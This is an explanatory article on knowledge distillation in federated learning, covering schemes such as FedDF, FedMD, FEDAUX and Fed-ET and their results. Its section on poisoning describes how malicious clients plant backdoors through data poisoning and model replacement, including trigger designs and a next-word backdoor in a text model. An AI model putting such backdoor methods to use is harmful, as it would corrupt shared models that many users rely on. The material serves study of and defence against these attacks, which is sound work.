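# Knowledge distillation in federated learning of large pretrained models: how it works and how it changes exposure to poisoning and backdoors

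## Federated learning, distillation and backdoors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines these results into a shared model without ever holding the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful training data, but much of it is private.

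Federated learning usually combines client models by averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This works only if every client trains the same network. A developer trains a large pretrained model, also called a foundation model, on broad data, and others then adapt it to particular tasks. Using the same one on every client is hard because a data centre can run a far bigger model than a phone can. In server-side distillation, the server instead trains its own model to imitate the outputs of the clients' models. With either method, the server relies on contributions it cannot fully check, and some may come from people who want the shared model to fail.

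### A round of federated averaging

Federated averaging proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$, makes several passes of gradient descent over its own $n_k$ examples, and returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The server then takes the weighted mean:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

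The server computes the mean separately for each parameter. If three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples return the values 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for a parameter, its new value is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. A client that overstates the size of its dataset gains weight in this sum. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, therefore weights all clients equally.

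How often a client takes part depends on the kind of federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between cross-silo and cross-device federations. A cross-silo federation typically has 2 to 100 clients, such as hospitals or banks, and each can join every round. A cross-device federation may have up to ten billion phones or other devices, of which the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 per round, so each device will probably join only once. A dishonest hospital therefore gets many more chances to influence the model than a dishonest phone owner with a single phone, though the phone owner may control other phones as well.

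Averaging works less well when client datasets come from different distributions, or are "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They divided the training images among 100 clients, 600 each, either after shuffling them or after sorting them so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. With the same network and settings (five passes over the local data, in batches of ten), the shared model reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on the shuffled data and after 229 on the sorted data. Training only on twos and sevens, for example, shifts a client's parameters toward separating those two digits and makes its model worse at recognizing the other eight, which averaging then has to correct in each round.

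Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that clients' data can differ in features and quantity as well as labels, and warn that attackers can exploit all of these differences. Honest clients' updates already differ from one another, so a harmful update stands out less.

Differing architectures are a worse obstacle, because a network with a million parameters and one with a hundred million have no parameters in common to average. Even with identical architectures, federated averaging depends on the models starting from the same values, which the server provides each round by sending out $w_t$. McMahan and colleagues trained two copies of one digit-recognition network on 600 examples each. The average of the two performed badly when the copies had started from different random values, but when they had started from the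 same values, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either copy.

### Distillation

Distillation avoids the problem because it never compares parameters. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) treated what a network has learned as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network with a different architecture can also learn. They wanted to compress a large model, or an ensemble, into a small model that takes little compute to run. One model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, on a set of inputs called the transfer set. These inputs need no labels because the teacher's outputs are used instead.

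A classifier first computes one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, which are the classifier's predictions:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. In ordinary use it is 1, and a higher value flattens the probabilities.

Suppose a teacher model classifies pictures as cars, garbage trucks or carrots, and for a photograph of a BMW it computes the logits 6, 2 and −2. (The three objects come from an example by Hinton and colleagues; the numbers are invented.) Suppose a half-trained student computes 6, −2 and 2, so it also recognises the car but ranks the carrot above the truck.

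| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

The label only identifies the picture as a car. The teacher's probabilities also show that it considers the BMW about 55 times as likely to be a garbage truck as a carrot, which is information about how it will classify pictures it has not seen. At T = 1, both of these probabilities are tiny and barely affect training, but at T = 4 they are large enough to notice easily.

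To measure how far the student's probabilities $q_i$ are from the teacher's, distillation commonly uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree:

$$L = T^2 \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Hinton and colleagues write the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that depends on the teacher, so the student's training is the same. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients shrinking roughly as $1/T^2$ when the temperature rises. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the weight of the imitation loss relative to any ordinary label loss used in training.

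In the example, the student and the teacher have the same label-based loss, 0.018, because both give the car a probability of 0.982 at T = 1. The distillation loss at T = 4 is 16 × 0.155, or about 2.5. A gradient step on this loss leaves the car's logit unchanged, raises the truck's and lowers the carrot's. At T = 1 the same loss would be only 0.07. At very high temperatures, minimizing the distillation loss amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits, provided that the logits for each input average zero.

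A large teacher network made 67 errors on the MNIST test set, and a smaller student network trained on labels alone made 146. When the student also had to match the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. After they corrected the student's bias against threes by adjusting a single number, it classified 98.6% of the test threes correctly. The teacher's outputs on other digits had evidently held enough information for the student to learn what a 3 looks like.

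A student can also learn from several teachers at once by imitating the average of their predictions. Hinton and colleagues did this with ten speech-recognition networks. A single network classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly and the ten together classified 61.1%, while one student of the same size as a single network reached 60.8%. Server-side distillation, as in FedDF, uses the clients' models as the teachers and the server's model as the student.

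### Poisoning and backdoors

A client controlled by an attacker, known as a malicious or Byzantine client, can send the server anything in the right format. Some attackers use untargeted poisoning to lower the shared model's overall accuracy. Others plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger they chose. Untargeted poisoning will show up the first time the model is tested, but a backdoor will not.

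Attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data on a client but leaves the training procedure alone. The simplest version flips labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker makes small changes to the examples and keeps their labels. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for cases where the attacker cannot change labels. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training procedure or with the parameters that the client sends.

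Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced model poisoning and showed that it is much stronger than data poisoning. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, data poisoning needed 400 malicious clients to make the backdoor work half the time, while their attack, model replacement, needed 8. Averaging dilutes a poisoned contribution of normal size, so in model replacement a malicious client scales up its parameters to cancel the dilution.

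Surveys tend to associate each poisoning method with a particular aim, though the two are only loosely linked. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, describes data poisoning as mostly targeted and model poisoning as mostly untargeted. *XFED* (2026) partly supports this, reporting that data poisoning has done little to lower a shared model's overall accuracy. Model replacement is an exception, because it is a form of model poisoning with a targeted aim, planting a backdoor.

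An experiment with traffic signs shows how researchers measure a backdoor. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, divided 4,000 pictures among eight clients, two of them malicious. Each malicious client held 100 pictures of stop signs with a small blue cap edited in above the sign, all relabelled as a different traffic sign. The cap is the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the shared model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of new stop signs with a cap that it takes for the attacker's chosen sign. Under federated averaging a simple version of the attack gave 94.5% clean accuracy and a 96.6% attack success rate. A refined version gave 97.4% and 100%. With the six honest clients alone, clean accuracy was 96.8%, so an operator who checked only that figure would have had no cause for alarm. (Two malicious clients in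 eight is a large share, and both joined every round.)

The two measures have to be read together, because a model that classified every picture as the attacker's chosen sign would have a perfect attack success rate but be useless to everyone, including the attacker.

Backdoors in text models work the same way. Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit comments, while a tenth of the clients taught it to continue the trigger "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". The attack success rate is the share of test passages ending in the trigger after which the model predicts "delicious". In place of clean accuracy, they used perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). With model replacement, the attack success rate stayed above 95% throughout the attack and for 200 rounds after it stopped.

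Triggers may be artificial or natural. The standard artificial trigger is a white patch of a few pixels in the same place on every image, and the attacker must add it to an image to set off the backdoor. Natural triggers, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call semantic, are features of the scene itself. In one of their examples, the model classifies any car with a racing stripe as a bird. Nobody has to edit the image, so an innocent user can set off the backdoor. Herath and colleagues also used sunglasses, which made a model classify a person's hair as black. The blue cap falls between the two kinds, because someone could attach one to a real sign but hardly any signs have one. The distinction matters for distillation because a public set of photographs is unlikely to contain the attacker's white patch but may well contain people in sunglasses.

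Attackers can also split the artificial trigger into fragments, one for each malicious client, or optimise its pixels against the current shared model. In edge-case attacks, the trigger is a rare type of input that honest clients seldom hold. Dao and colleagues compared these attacks under federated averaging, with a tenth of the clients malicious and the server choosing participants at random. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the last 30 of 300 rounds of attack.

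| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 65.2 |
| Patch split among clients | 37.8 | 0.2 |
| Edge-case inputs | 46.6 | 91.6 |
| Optimised patch (A3FL) | 96.9 | 60.1 |
| Optimised by a trigger generator (IBA) | 100.0 | 97.6 |

On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers succeeded up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, because the optimisation finds patterns that also fool an unpoisoned model. A high attack success rate is therefore evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that it exceeds the rate on an unpoisoned model.

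All these results come from federations that average parameters, so anything a malicious client builds into its model enters the average directly. In the purest form of distillation, the server's model learns only from the clients' outputs on the transfer set, and a backdoor has no obvious way to reach it if no input there contains the trigger. But Hinton and colleagues' student model learned to recognize handwritten threes from a transfer set that contained none, so a backdoor may also transfer without its trigger.

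## How a server distils client models into one

Server-side distillation can build on averaging instead of replacing it. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) proposed FedDF (federated distillation fusion), a hybrid scheme that starts with a full round of federated averaging. The clients send parameters, and the server averages them and then trains the averaged model further by distillation. In a prediction-only scheme, the clients send only their models' outputs on the transfer set.

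### A round of FedDF

1. The server and a random subset $S_t$ of the clients carry out a round of federated averaging. The server keeps the uploaded parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$ and uses their weighted average, $v_0$, as the student's starting point.
2. The server draws a batch $d$ of unlabelled inputs from the transfer set, runs every uploaded model on it and averages the models' logits for each input.
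3. The server adjusts the student so that its predictions move closer to the softmax of the averaged logits.

The server repeats steps 2 and 3 $N$ times with new batches, and the result $v_N$ becomes the next shared model $w_{t+1}$. Each repetition is one step of gradient descent:

$$v_j = v_{j-1} - \eta\, \nabla_{v_{j-1}} \mathrm{KL}\!\left( \sigma\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{k \in S_t} f(w_{t+1}^{k}, d)\Big) \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(f(v_{j-1}, d)\big) \right)$$

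Here $f(w, d)$ is the logits that a model with parameters $w$ computes on the batch $d$, $\sigma$ is the softmax at temperature 1, and $\eta$ is the step size. A client's dataset size affects its weight in the starting average but not in the target, where all clients count equally.

The loss needs no labels, but Lin and colleagues' server used a labelled validation set to stop distilling once accuracy had levelled off for 1,000 steps, or after 10,000 steps at most. Every step runs all the teachers on 128 inputs, which would take a lot of compute with large models. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 100 steps were enough to come close to the best accuracy.

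The clients do no more work than under federated averaging, and they upload just as much. *Adaptive Heterogeneous Compression for Resource-Efficient Federated Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same hybrid design. It treats this upload as the design's main weakness and lets each client choose how to compress it.

When clients use several architectures, the server keeps one student model per architecture. It initializes each student by averaging the parameters of the clients with that architecture, then trains every student on logits averaged over all the clients. A client with a small network therefore receives a small network that has also learned from the large ones. A server model larger than any client's cannot start from an average of client parameters. FedMKT and other schemes for language models handle that case.

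### Three clients and one target

Suppose three clients classify pictures as cars, trucks or ships. Client A has pictures of cars and trucks, client B of trucks and ships, and client C of cars and ships. Each client uses a different image classifier, either ResNet-20, ShuffleNetV2 or ResNet-32. Lin and colleagues mixed these three architectures in an experiment, but the numbers in this example are invented. The transfer set includes a photograph of a bus, which belongs to none of the three classes.

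| | Car | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A, logits | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| Client B, logits | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Client C, logits | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| Average of the logits | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Target (softmax of the average) | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.035 |

Client C's training data contained no trucks, and its model gives "car" a probability of 0.99. The other two models outweigh it, but the target still assigns a quarter of the probability to "car".

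The gradient of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability for that class minus the target's. If the student gives each class a probability of one third, the gradients are 0.07 for the car, −0.37 for the truck and 0.30 for the ship. A gradient descent step therefore lowers the car's logit slightly, raises the truck's and lowers the ship's. The models' architectures made no difference as long as all the models listed the same classes in the same order.

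Averaging the three clients' predictions instead of their logits would give 0.37, 0.62 and 0.01. A client can gain influence over averaged logits by producing very large ones, but its predictions always add up to 1, which limits its influence on their average.

Each architecture in the example has only one client, so there is nothing to average in step 1. Each of the three students starts as a copy of its client's model, and all three then train towards the same target.

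### What FedDF achieved in 2020

Lin and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-8, a very small network by today's standards. They divided the training images among 20 clients and used CIFAR-100 as the transfer set. A parameter α controlled how much the clients' data differed, from nearly the same mix of classes on every client at α = 100 to a single class per client as α approached zero.

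The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach a target accuracy when 8 of the 20 clients joined each round and made 40 passes over their data. FedProx penalises a client's model for moving far from the shared one, and FedAvgM adds momentum to the server's updates.

| Method | Rounds to 80% accuracy, α = 1 | Rounds to 75% accuracy, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 104 | 325 |
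| FedProx | 87 | 229 |
| FedAvgM | 78 | 224 |
| FedDF | 20 | 39 |

On strongly non-IID data, FedDF needed about an eighth as many rounds as federated averaging. Variation between runs (a standard deviation of 82 rounds for averaging and 10 for FedDF) was too small to explain the gap. Doubling the number of teachers, from 8 clients per round to 16, reduced FedDF's total to 20 rounds, while averaging still needed 312.

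The set-up favoured FedDF in two ways. Forty local passes make the clients' models more different from one another, which improves an ensemble but hurts an average. ResNet-8 also used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the current batch and often fails when clients' data differ. Replacing it with group normalisation, which doesn't use batch statistics, raised federated averaging's accuracy after 100 rounds from 62.2% to 68.4% at α = 0.1. FedDF reached 71.4% with batch normalisation, so its lead fell from nine points to three.

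An ablation in the paper's appendix tested how much the student's starting point matters. The student started each round either from the new average, as usual, or from the previous round's student. The figures are accuracies after 100 rounds. Those for plain averaging come from another experiment with the same settings.

| Method | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FedDF, starting from the average | 80.4% | 71.8% |
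| FedDF, starting from the previous student | 74.1% | 62.9% |
| Federated averaging alone | 72.7% | 62.4% |

Distillation was barely better than averaging alone when the student did not start from the average of the client models. Most of FedDF's advantage came from combining the two, so the result is only weak evidence for schemes that cannot average. Starting from the average also puts the clients' parameters, and any backdoor in them, into the student before distillation begins.

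The server's choice of optimiser also mattered. With plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, FedDF reached only 57.3% at α = 0.1, worse than without distillation.

### Sending predictions instead of parameters

FedMD, an earlier scheme, has no server model. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, designed it for organisations such as hospitals that want to build their own models and keep the details to themselves. Each participant first trains its model on a labelled public dataset and then on its own data. After that, every round has five steps:

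1. Each participant computes its model's logits on part of the public dataset and sends them to the server.
2. The server averages the logits for each public input.
3. The participants download the averages.
4. Each participant trains its model to match them.
5. Each participant trains for a few more passes on its own data.

The server only does arithmetic and has only black-box access to each model. The amount each participant sends depends on the number of inputs and classes, not on the model's size. In one test, Li and Wang used CIFAR-10 as the public dataset and six classes of CIFAR-100 as private data. Each round used 5,000 public images, so with a logit for each of the 16 classes, a participant sends 80,000 numbers per round. Uploading a model with a billion parameters would take 12,500 times as many.

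Ten participants, each with a different network, gained an average of about 20% in accuracy over training alone, and usually came only a few per cent below the accuracy they could have reached by pooling their data. Some had only three private examples per class, so they had a lot to gain.

The public data have to fit the task more closely than in FedDF, because they need labels and each model's output layer must cover the public classes as well as the private ones. DS-FL (Itahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2020) works with unlabelled public data. *FEDAUX* (Sattler, Korjakow and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the schemes that save communication by sending predictions instead of models. A scheme by Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2018) needs no transfer set. Instead, each client sends its average logits for each label. According to Lin and colleagues, the scheme's quality on MNIST is about 15% lower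 than that of federated averaging.

A server that receives only predictions can also train its own student. It averages the predictions, trains the student to match the averages on the transfer set, and sends the averages back so that the clients can train their models to match them too. The student must start from random weights, public pretraining or its weights from the previous round, because the server has no client parameters to average.

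| Scheme | What clients send | Who trains on the averaged outputs | Does the server hold client parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Parameters | Nobody | Yes |
| FedDF (hybrid) | Parameters | The server | Yes |
| FedMD | Logits on labelled public data | The clients | No |
| DS-FL | Predictions on unlabelled public data | The clients, and the server if it keeps a model | No |
| Prediction-only with a server student | Predictions on the transfer set | The server, and often the clients | No |

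In *Training Heterogeneous Client Models using Knowledge Distillation in Serverless Federated Learning*, Chadha, Khera and colleagues (2024) ran FedMD and FedDF for 20 rounds with 100 clients that used a mix of architectures. On handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the public data, FedMD reached a best accuracy of 96% on IID data and FedDF reached 97%. At α = 0.1, FedDF still reached 94.8%, while FedMD's accuracy fell by 46.5% on average.

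The gap partly reflects the schemes' different purposes. Chadha and colleagues tested the clients' own models for FedMD, each of which had just finished training on a few digits, and the server's student models for FedDF. A client that only sees twos and sevens may not need a model that recognises much else. When the task was to predict the next character in Shakespeare, neither scheme did worse on non-IID data. FedMD's best accuracy was 36% on IID data and 37.8% on non-IID data, and FedDF's was 40% and 43%. FedMD's clients had already learned to predict characters from a public text by Nietzsche.

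This evidence favours the hybrid scheme for an operator who mainly wants an accurate shared model. Prediction-only schemes, however, need less communication and keep models private, and one of them, Cronus, also resists malicious clients.

### Choosing the transfer set

The transfer set can come from the clients' own domain, from another domain or from a generator. Data from the clients' domain are the obvious choice but often hard to get, because clients use federated learning to avoid sharing them. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on news topics and film reviews, they set aside half of the original training texts, without labels, as the transfer set. FedDF learned faster than federated averaging and ended up more accurate, but a real federation would need another source for such texts.

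Using transfer data from another domain reduced accuracy surprisingly little. In a test with three architectures, CIFAR-10 students distilled on CIFAR-100 were about as accurate as the ensemble of their teachers. The loss grew to around six percentage points when the task was ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the transfer set was the far less varied STL-10. The transfer set can also be small. In another test, distillation gave reasonably good results with about half as many images as a single client held.

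Pictures from BigGAN, an image generator trained beforehand without the clients' data, worked about as well as real ones. Using random noise instead caused a steep drop in accuracy, evidently because a network's outputs on noise contain little information about how it classifies photographs.

Sattler and colleagues tried FedDF with eight transfer sets, again with ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10. At α = 100, accuracy ranged only from 79.3% to 80.9%, and the best set consisted of photographs of house numbers, although CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles. This doesn't show that house numbers make a good transfer set, because the student was already good before distillation began, judging by a similar experiment in which federated averaging alone reached 82.2% and FedDF 81.4%. They also distilled gently, with a learning rate a twentieth of Lin and colleagues'. Starting from averaged weights may therefore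 have hidden how little the student learned from the house numbers. A student trained only on predictions doesn't have that starting point, so its transfer set probably matters more.

Public data can also be used for pretraining, which raises a question about the comparison between distillation and averaging. Sattler and colleagues pretrained a network on the unlabelled STL-10 images and started both methods from it. The figures are accuracies with 20 clients, 8 of which joined each round.

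| Method | α = 100 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 82.2% | 23.6% |
| FedDF | 81.4% | 27.8% |
| Federated averaging, pretrained | 89.5% | 32.1% |
| FedDF, pretrained | 88.9% | 39.3% |

When clients had similar data, averaging with a pretrained network beat FedDF without one by eight points. Sattler and colleagues point out that comparing a method that uses public data with one that does not means little. When both methods used a pretrained network, FedDF was ahead only if the clients' data differed sharply. The pretrained results are more relevant to large models, which come pretrained, although ResNet-8 is a poor stand-in for a large model.

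### When averaged outputs make a bad teacher

Even the pretrained FedDF reached only 39.3% accuracy when most clients had pictures of a single class. A model trained only on frogs will label almost any image a frog, and FedDF gives its predictions the same weight as every other model's on every input. Lin and colleagues' theory also reflects this problem, since their upper bound on the ensemble's error grows with the average distance between each client's data distribution and the overall one.

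Sattler and colleagues' method, FEDAUX, weights each client's logits by how closely the input resembles that client's data:

$$\text{target}(x) = \sigma\!\left( \frac{\sum_{k} s_k(x)\, f_k(x)}{\sum_{k} s_k(x)} \right)$$

Each client obtains the score $s_k(x)$ by training a simple classifier to distinguish its own data from a sample of the public data. The score is high for inputs that the classifier classifies as the client's own. In the bus example, if client C had a score of 0.1 and the other two had 0.45 each, the target's probability for "truck" would rise from 0.71 to 0.97.

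The next table shows accuracies at α = 0.01 with 40 clients. FEDAUX uses the same pretraining as the method in the middle column, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the weights.

| Transfer set | FedDF | FedDF, pretrained | FEDAUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 27.9% | 43.0% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet, devices | 26.3% | 35.9% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet, birds | 30.1% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
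| House numbers | 28.1% | 29.6% | 43.7% |

The weights added 14 to 36 points, far more than any choice of transfer set did for FedDF. They also made that choice important, since results were now 33 points lower with house numbers than with STL-10. The scores are useful only when the inputs resemble some clients' data more than others', and house numbers are as unlike one client's frogs as another's ships.

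The scores reveal something about the clients' data, so each client adds noise to its scoring classifier before sending it. The method also depends on clients training this classifier honestly.

Differences between client architectures may also make training unstable. In *Feature Distillation is the Better Choice for Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several logit-distillation methods on CIFAR-10. Training was fast and stable when the client models were identical, but when they differed, accuracy rose at first, then fluctuated and never reached the best value. They argue that different networks form different internal representations of the same image, which averaging only the final outputs cannot reconcile.

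Their alternative, FedFD, distils features, the list of numbers a network computes just before its final classifying layer. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a richer form of transfer than matching outputs. Features from different architectures can't simply be averaged, because the lists differ in length and the tenth number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the tenth in another's. FedFD therefore averages features only among clients with the same architecture. For each architecture, the server also learns a projection, a matrix that converts the student's features into that architecture's.

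To keep the architectures from pulling the student in conflicting directions, FedFD forces the columns of each projection to be orthogonal. It builds the projection from a square matrix $W$ with $W^{T} = -W$. The matrix exponential of such a $W$ is always orthogonal:

$$\exp(W)\exp(W)^{T} = \exp(W + W^{T}) = \exp(0) = I$$

The server can then adjust $W$ by ordinary gradient descent without ever losing orthogonality.

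Li and colleagues report up to 16.09% higher test accuracy than earlier methods. Their diagnosis is less certain than this improvement, because Lin and colleagues also mixed three architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that distilling logits made training steadier than averaging did. One difference is that Li and colleagues' server also averages the parameters shared by the different architectures, which could itself cause instability. Feature distillation also requires the server to have access to the inside of each client's model, which removes some of the independence that made distillation attractive.

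A third line of work tries to filter out poor predictions from the teacher models. Lin and colleagues already needed a crude filter when they trained VGG-9, a network without normalisation layers, because some clients returned models that did no better than chance. The server tested each model on a validation set and dropped these. Federated averaging reached 78.3% accuracy with this filter and 7.5% without it.

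Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *FedeKD*, filter input by input instead, and on the clients. Each client has a large private model and a small proxy model. It trains the proxy to imitate the private model and sends only the proxy to the server, which averages the proxies and returns the result. The client then distils this shared proxy into its private model, using its own data, so FedeKD needs no public transfer set. For each input, a gate compares the private model's predictions $p$ with the proxy's predictions $q$:

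$$E = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big)}{H(p) + H(q)}, \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\tilde{E})}$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is low when a model is confident, so confident contradictions count most against the proxy. $\tilde{E}$ is $E$ measured in standard deviations above or below the batch average. An input with average disagreement gets a weight of 0.5, and one a standard deviation above the average gets 0.27.

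Nguyen and colleagues tested FedeKD with six clients on six datasets, four of them for classification. They measured how much worse clients did than if they had trained alone. FedeKD reduced this harm more than the other methods at α = 0.1, and about as much as the best of them at α = 0.5.

However, the gate measures disagreement rather than error. If client C's private model confidently classifies a truck as a car and the shared proxy correctly disagrees, the gate gives the correction a low weight. The gate also never rejects a proxy outright, because it compares inputs only within a batch. Even if the proxy is wrong about every input, the inputs on which it disagrees least with the private model still get weights above 0.5.

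## Distillation between large server models and small client models

In most of the schemes above, the server's model is about as large as the clients' models. This is rarely practical with large pretrained models. LLaMA2-7B, an openly available language model with seven billion parameters, takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training needs more memory. An iPhone 16 has 8 gigabytes of memory. A hospital with suitable hardware would still have to download and upload those 14 gigabytes every round. Clients cannot get a copy of some models at all. The owners of closed models such as GPT-4 keep the parameters to themselves and sell access through an interface, as Fan, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models*.

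The large model therefore stays on the server, and each client trains a small model on its private data. The server cannot average the weights of the large and small models, but it can use distillation to transfer knowledge from the small models to the large one. Distillation originally worked in the opposite direction, from a large teacher to a small student.

### Low-rank adapters

There is a cheaper way to fine-tune a large model, which solves part of the problem. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pretrained parameters as they are and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices:

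$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

$W$ is the original matrix, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. If $d$ is 2,048 and $r$ is 8, $W$ has 4.2 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 32,768. Training changes only these two small matrices, which make up the adapter.

Clients can then run federated averaging on the adapters alone. *Federated Co-tuning Framework for Large and Small Language Models* (Fan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used adapters with 3.15 million parameters for OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1,316 million parameters, or 0.24% of the total. But every client still has to hold the full model and run it at each training step. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained with, so clients with different models cannot average their adapters.

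### Larger students for image classifiers

Researchers first tried larger server models on images. In FedGKT (2020), clients sent the server the internal features that their small networks computed for each private example, and the server's larger network learned from one client at a time. *FedGEMS* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2021) let the server learn from all clients together. Sixteen clients each trained a ResNet-11 with 128,000 parameters, and the server trained a ResNet-56 with 591,000. Both models are tiny, but the server's model, the student, is more than four times as large as the client models that teach it.

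FedGEMS is a prediction-only scheme with a labelled public dataset, which in the experiments was half of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The labels let the server decide for each public image whether it needs the clients:

- If the server's model classifies the image correctly, it trains on the label, and the server stores the model's logits.
- If the model is wrong now but was right in an earlier round, it trains on the label and on its own stored logits.
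- If the model has never been right, the server asks the clients for their logits. It ignores clients that give the wrong class and weights the others by their confidence.

In selective transfer, the server trains its model to match a client's outputs only where this is expected to improve the model. On CIFAR-10 with shuffled private data, the server's model reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 86.6% when averaging all clients' logits without selection.

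A server with no clients is a more informative baseline. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 reached 84.0% when trained only on the labelled public images and 91.3% when trained on all the public and private images. Adding clients closed a little over half of this gap. On CIFAR-100 it closed less than a third (65.4% without clients, 69.1% with them and 78.1% on the pooled data). The clients' own accuracy rose far more, from 41.6% when they trained alone to 81.9% on CIFAR-10, because they also trained on the public images and received the server's logits for them.

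As training went on, the server needed help with fewer images, and eventually with none. This cut the clients' combined uploads from 15,625 to 266 kilobytes per round. It also means the clients influenced the server mainly in the early rounds.

Labelled public data are hard to find for many tasks. Cho, Manoel and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Knowledge Transfer for Training Large Models in Federated Learning*, proposed Fed-ET, which does without the labels. As in FedDF, clients upload their models and the server runs them on unlabelled inputs. Without labels, the server cannot tell which clients are right, so it goes by how confident they are. It measures confidence by the variance of a client's predicted probabilities, which is high when one class gets nearly all of the probability:

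$$\text{weight}_k(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k(x))}{\sum_l \mathrm{Var}(p_l(x))}$$

A client's confidence is a less reliable guide than a label to whether its prediction is correct. In the earlier bus example, client C, whose training data contains no trucks, would get the largest of the three weights (0.37) because it is the most confident, although the other two clients would still outvote it.

The server trains its model using the class with the highest weighted score as the label. An additional loss term, with weight λ, pulls the model towards the predictions of the clients that disagreed with this consensus. All the models in Fed-ET end in the same small block of layers. Before distillation begins, the server averages the clients' blocks and puts the result into its own model.

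Cho and colleagues ran the image tests with 100 clients, ten per round. The clients trained small convolutional networks, ResNet-8 or ResNet-18, and the server trained VGG-19. They also ran a language test, classifying tweets from the Sent140 dataset as positive or negative, with 106 Twitter users as clients and Mini-BERT, a small version of the pretrained language model BERT, as the server's model. The table shows accuracies in per cent for the image tests with strongly non-IID data (α = 0.1). Scaffold corrects for drift between clients' updates, and MOON penalises differences between the internal representations of the client and server models. The three averaging methods required the large model on every client.

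| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sent140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 71.2 | 30.2 | 71.5 |
| Scaffold | 75.1 | 30.6 | 73.3 |
| MOON | 75.7 | 33.7 | – |
| FedDF | 73.8 | 31.9 | 72.2 |
| Fed-ET | 78.7 | 35.8 | 75.8 |

Fed-ET also needed less communication than federated averaging. To reach 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the server and clients exchanged 26 billion parameters with Fed-ET and 72 billion with federated averaging. When clients differed less (α = 0.5), MOON matched Fed-ET on CIFAR-10 and beat it by half a percentage point on CIFAR-100.

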